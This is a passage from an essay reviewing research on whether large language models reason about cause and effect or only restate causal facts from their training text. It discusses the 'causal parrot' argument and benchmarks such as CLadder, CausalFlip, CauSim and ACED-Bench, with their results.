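The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2020, states that data from a lower level of the hierarchy do not in general determine the answers at a higher one. Inferring the effects of interventions from observational data therefore requires causal assumptions as well.

The hospital table shows why. If the numbers stayed the same but the first column recorded a complication that developed after treatment, and doctors had given the drug at random, the drug would raise the complication rate from 20% to 80%. The correct recovery rates under intervention would then be 58% with the drug and 70% without it. So the same numbers can describe a helpful drug or a harmful one, depending on what the column means. Corr2Cause allows for such cases by counting a claim as valid only if it holds in every causal graph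 that fits the premise.

The theorem does not rule out that a model trained on passively collected text could answer questions about interventions. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Parrots* that text contains conclusions about causes as well as observations. For example, a sentence reporting that a drug raised recovery from 55% to 70% in a randomised trial records the result of an intervention, even though the model is trained to predict it like any other string.

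The main example in the "causal parrot" argument is the correlation between countries' chocolate consumption and their number of Nobel laureates. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. Each rich country has an even chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, an even chance of having many laureates, while poor countries have neither. Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, half have many laureates. If someone made every country eat a lot of chocolate, the share of all countries with many laureates would stay at a quarter. A text stating that wealth causes both and chocolate causes nothing is enough to show that the answer is a quarter rather than a half. A learner can therefore answer a question about an intervention by reading, without running an experiment.

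The theorem is even less relevant to tests that supply the causal graph and the probabilities in the question, because the model only has to calculate and has nothing to infer from data.

### Restating causal facts

Zečević and colleagues base their "causal parrot" argument on this loophole. The name adapts "stochastic parrots", an earlier label for LLMs. They conjecture that an LLM answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the fact and repeating it reduced the training error. They also distinguish knowing a causal fact from understanding it: someone who infers from measurements that altitude affects temperature understands the relation, while someone who reads it on Wikipedia only knows it. By that standard, most people know most of the causal facts they rely on without understanding them, and Zečević and colleagues grant that people often recall such facts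 instead of working them out.

They call their experiments favourable but not conclusive evidence for the conjecture. When they asked LLMs whether one named variable causes another, the answers matched accepted causal graphs poorly, and GPT-3's graphs changed with the wording of the question. But one of their results counts against the conjecture. They gave models short chains such as "X causes Y and Y causes Z" and asked whether X causes Z. Six of the 15 questions used invented words, including "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-3 got all six wrong, and GPT-4 got them all right. No training text contains facts about what a Quab causes. This result fits the conjecture only if "fact" also covers general patterns of inference, and then the conjecture no longer separates restating from reasoning. Six questions are a small sample, though larger tests have since used the same idea.

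Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) drew a more favourable conclusion in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*. They reported strong results on several causal tasks, including the Tübingen pairs, which involve identifying the cause in each of 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature. Statistical methods use measurements of the two variables, while an LLM gets only their names. Zečević and colleagues object that some of the accepted answers are educated guesses and that recalling a cause from its name isn't causal inference.

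Kıcıman and colleagues consider the knowledge valuable in itself, because an LLM can use what it has read to propose a causal graph. In the hospital example, somebody has to know that severity comes before treatment and complications come after it, which can't be learned from the numbers. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) take a similar position in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*. They judge that LLMs can answer questions from existing causal knowledge like several domain experts combined, but can't yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily.

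The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Kıcıman and colleagues accept that models may be exploiting causal facts in text, and Zečević and colleagues think LLMs could give causal research a head start. They mainly differ over whether to call this causal reasoning. Whether models can do more than restate those facts is a separate question, and testing it requires problems whose answers are not in the training text.

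### New events and flipped answers

In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems in the news. They downloaded BBC and Guardian articles from January to April 2024, after the tested models' training data ended, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn them into 3,461 multiple-choice questions about causes and effects. The questions come in an easy and a hard version, and the hard version includes false cause-and-effect pairs as distractors. The table compares accuracy on these questions with accuracy on three earlier benchmarks. The models had probably seen the text of those benchmarks or similar text.

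| Model | COPA | e-CARE | CausalNet | New, easy | New, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 61.6% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.7% | 77.8% | 85.7% | 71.5% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.8% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.1% | 86.1% | 93.3% | 75.8% | 69.2% |

Every model did worse on the new questions. Chi and colleagues conclude that LLMs retrieve causal knowledge but cannot deduce new causal knowledge. They also argue, on theoretical grounds, that a model trained to predict the next word learns the order of words, which often differs from the order of causes and effects. The two orders do often differ, but this does not mean the model must confuse them.

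The drop in accuracy could also have other causes. The easy and hard versions come from the same articles, so they are equally new to the models, yet the scores differ by five to seven points. How the questions are written therefore matters too, and the earlier benchmarks may be easier. Claude 3 Opus also answered about three-quarters of the easy questions correctly, which is hard to explain if it could only repeat facts. Chi and colleagues gave the models retrieved general knowledge and a reminder of the goal, but this improved scores on the new questions by less than three points. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the articles are no longer new to current models.

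*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) pairs questions about the same events that have opposite answers. In one example, the monsoon season causes both umbrella sales and traffic jams. One question asks whether more umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon, and the answer is no. The other asks whether the monsoon causes more umbrella sales and traffic jams, and the answer is yes. The paper puts one question from each pair in the training set and the other in the test set, so a model that copies the answer from the most similar training question will be wrong. To keep the wording from giving the answer away, it also includes events with a different causal structure, for which the same two kinds of question have the opposite answers.

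They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B in three ways. One used answers alone, and another used answers preceded by written causal steps. The third gradually dropped the steps from the training objective, so that the model had to rely less on writing them out. Each test set has 1,000 questions.

| Training | Common cause | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
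| Written steps | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Steps gradually removed | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

An irrelevant passage placed before the steps lowered accuracy by 16 points on average for the model trained on written steps and by 9 points for the model whose steps were gradually removed during training. Wang and colleagues take the results as evidence that training on steps grounds answers in causal structure.

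The training may have produced much of the gain simply by giving the model more causal facts to recall, which is what a causal parrot would need. The written steps state facts about the causal graph, such as that no causal path leads from umbrella sales to traffic jams, and a model that learns these facts from one twin can use them on the other. The answers-only result also doesn't show that the model matched similar questions, since copying the twin's answer would have pushed its score well below the untrained model's. The study covers only one small model, so it is weak evidence about stronger ones.

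### Calculating from a causal model in the question

Each question in CLadder (2023), which shares several authors with Corr2Cause, supplies the causal model. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a program starts from a small causal graph of binary variables, computes the answer to a question at one of Pearl's three levels, and uses templates to turn everything into English. A typical item describes the graph in everyday words, lists some probabilities and asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether an action would make an outcome more likely.

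In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions of ten types with the program and used them to test models from several years. Guessing scores 50%.

| System | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |
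| Random forest | 86.8% | – |

Clarke and colleagues trained the random forest, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, on features such as question length, the first two probabilities, and whether the text contains phrases like "more likely". The method does no causal reasoning, but it can do well because the program that generates the questions leaves patterns in them. When a question asks whether an action raises the chance of an outcome, comparing the first two probabilities almost always gives the right answer, even if the question lists seven probabilities. The answer to one type of collider question depends only on whether the wording is "affect" or "not affect".

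Clarke and colleagues also removed information from the questions. Deleting the background and the causal graph, which the calculation is supposed to need, lowered five leading models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Deleting some or all of the probabilities made the answers impossible to calculate, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, removing the word "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely learned the program's patterns from copies of CLadder on the web.

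A high CLadder score doesn't establish causal reasoning, but the evidence doesn't show that the models use the random forest's shortcuts. The forest was trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same program, while the GPT models got none in the prompt. About a quarter of the questions ask for an overall probability or a correlation, which a model can calculate without the graph. The stories use familiar variables, so knowledge of everyday causes could explain some of the accuracy that remained when the questions omitted the probabilities.

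The gain from reasoning is also better explained by calculation than by memorised cues. On questions about overall probabilities, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 74.9% to 99.1% when it could reason first. Written steps help with calculation, but a model relying on a cue in the wording should do about as well when answering directly. In some reasoning models, the written steps affect the answer. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, replaced models' written steps with randomised ones. This reliably lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on all six tasks, but GPT-4's on only two.

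Clarke and colleagues' last test is harder to interpret. On CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names, every GPT model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, with or without reasoning. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. The models' ability on CLadder may not transfer. But it is odd that models of such different strength all scored at chance, and a problem with the questions, the labels or the one-word answer format could produce the same result.

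Generated questions could also serve as training data. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (May 2026) had LLMs write small programs in which each variable's value follows from the values of its causes and some background inputs. They gave the variables four-letter nonsense names so that knowledge of the world couldn't help answer the questions. For an intervention question, the program sets one variable to a value and computes the rest. A counterfactual question first requires working backwards from what happened to the background inputs.

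For instance, suppose each severe patient in the hospital example has a hidden strength of 0, 1 or 2, the drug adds 1, and patients recover if the total is at least 2. A patient who took the drug and did not recover must have strength 0, so that patient would not have recovered without it either. A patient who took the drug and recovered could have strength 1 or 2, so that patient might or might not have recovered without it. In such cases, Astorga and colleagues accept any answer that fits the observation.

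They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, by letting it attempt generated questions and fine-tuning it on its correct solutions, starting with programs with two variables and moving up to eight. The table gives accuracy on new programs with up to ten variables. An answer counts as correct only if the model gets every requested value right.

| Model | Nonsense names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
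| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The training text contained no facts about real causes, so the model can't have improved by learning such facts. It also improved, by about half as much, on medical programs it had never trained on, including ones described in ordinary language. Part of what it learned may be how to trace a computer program, which is a logical skill rather than a specifically causal one.

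All the models without this training, including GPT-5.5, did better when the variables had medical names, even though medical knowledge should be irrelevant because the program defines every rule. The medical programs may have been easier, but the difference could also be a content effect like the one on syllogisms, where familiar subject matter influences judgements about form. GPT-5.5 scored 44.7% on nonsense names, so it often made mistakes even when given every rule. That score also can't have come from recalled causal facts.

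### Deciding which experiments to run

These tests leave out part of what scientists do, because somebody else has posed the question and supplied the information. ACED-Bench (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026, in *ACED*) tests LLM agents that have to gather the evidence themselves.

In the main part, a system such as a greenhouse or a data centre is producing less than it should. The agent can measure signals and change any of about 25 controls. It can run 15 experiments, then must recommend a fix and explain the cause. A hidden causal model produces all the results. The names and units are realistic, but the program assigns each control's causal role at random, so an agent that relies on what it has read about greenhouses will often be wrong.

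Chen and colleagues accept a solution only if its fix achieves at least 90% of the improvement the best fix would bring and its explanation is mostly right. On 54 test systems, they accepted 43% of the solutions from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 32% from GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models scored below 4%.

The systems contain nine kinds of trap. The table gives the share of passing fixes for five of them.

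| Trap | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correlation points the wrong way, as in the hospital | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| One control improves the reported figure but not the real outcome | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Two separate causes each need a fix | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, and a second cause needs a fix | 0% | 6% | 0% |

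The GPT-6 figures rest on 18 attempts per trap, so 6% is a single success.

Models do much better when they are given a specific question. In a separate part of the benchmark, agents run experiments to answer questions such as whether one variable affects another. Nine of 17 models got at least 96% of these right with at least one agent design. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the strongest models in this part but almost never repaired a system.

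Because the evaluators know the hidden model, they can see where each investigation failed. GPT-6 Astra changed at least one relevant control by itself in 94% of its first-run attempts, but it ran a working fix in only 50%. When it didn't, it was usually missing a second control or the right dose. Most open models tested a relevant control by itself in fewer than half of their attempts. Across all models, agents that ran a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, but only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation.

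Some of the difficulty is in keeping track of earlier results. Normally an agent sees only its latest result and its own notes. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the full history, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%, though GPT-6.1 Sol did not improve. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 13 points when it was given 30 experiments instead of 15.

The benchmark also shows that finding a fix doesn't take much reasoning. A short program that ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tests them found a working fix for 51% of the systems, nearly as many as GPT-6 Astra's 53%. The program explained the causes poorly and failed on the last two traps in the table. The agents had to read a description and write their own requests, while the program used the controls' identifiers and kept all the data. The benchmark compares agents with programs, so it doesn't show how well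 human scientists would do.

### Which version of the argument survives

The 2026 results rule out the conjecture in its original form, that every correct causal answer restates a fact from the training text. GPT-5.5 traced the effects of interventions on variables with nonsense names, and GPT-6 Astra repaired systems whose causal structure the benchmark had assigned at random. Zečević and colleagues supported the conjecture by arguing that LLMs learn from text instead of physical measurements and that observational data can't settle causal questions. These reasons don't apply to an agent in ACED-Bench, which receives measurements and runs its own interventions, so it has the kind of data that the causal hierarchy theorem requires for questions about the effects of interventions.

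A narrower version of the argument holds that high scores on a public benchmark such as CLadder may come from patterns that models learned from its published examples. This remains plausible, although the gains from reasoning suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping both the examples and the program that generates them private, or at least comparing LLMs with a simple model trained on the public data.

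The best-supported version of the "causal parrot" argument concerns investigation, and it resembles Zhang and colleagues' 2023 distinction between existing and new knowledge. Most models are much better at answering causal questions they are given than at finding out what causes what. The strongest models of late 2026 can do some of this investigation, but they rarely succeed when a problem has two separate causes. "Parrot" is a poor name for that weakness because GPT-6 Astra usually tests the right control in the right direction, then fails to find the dose or combination that works.
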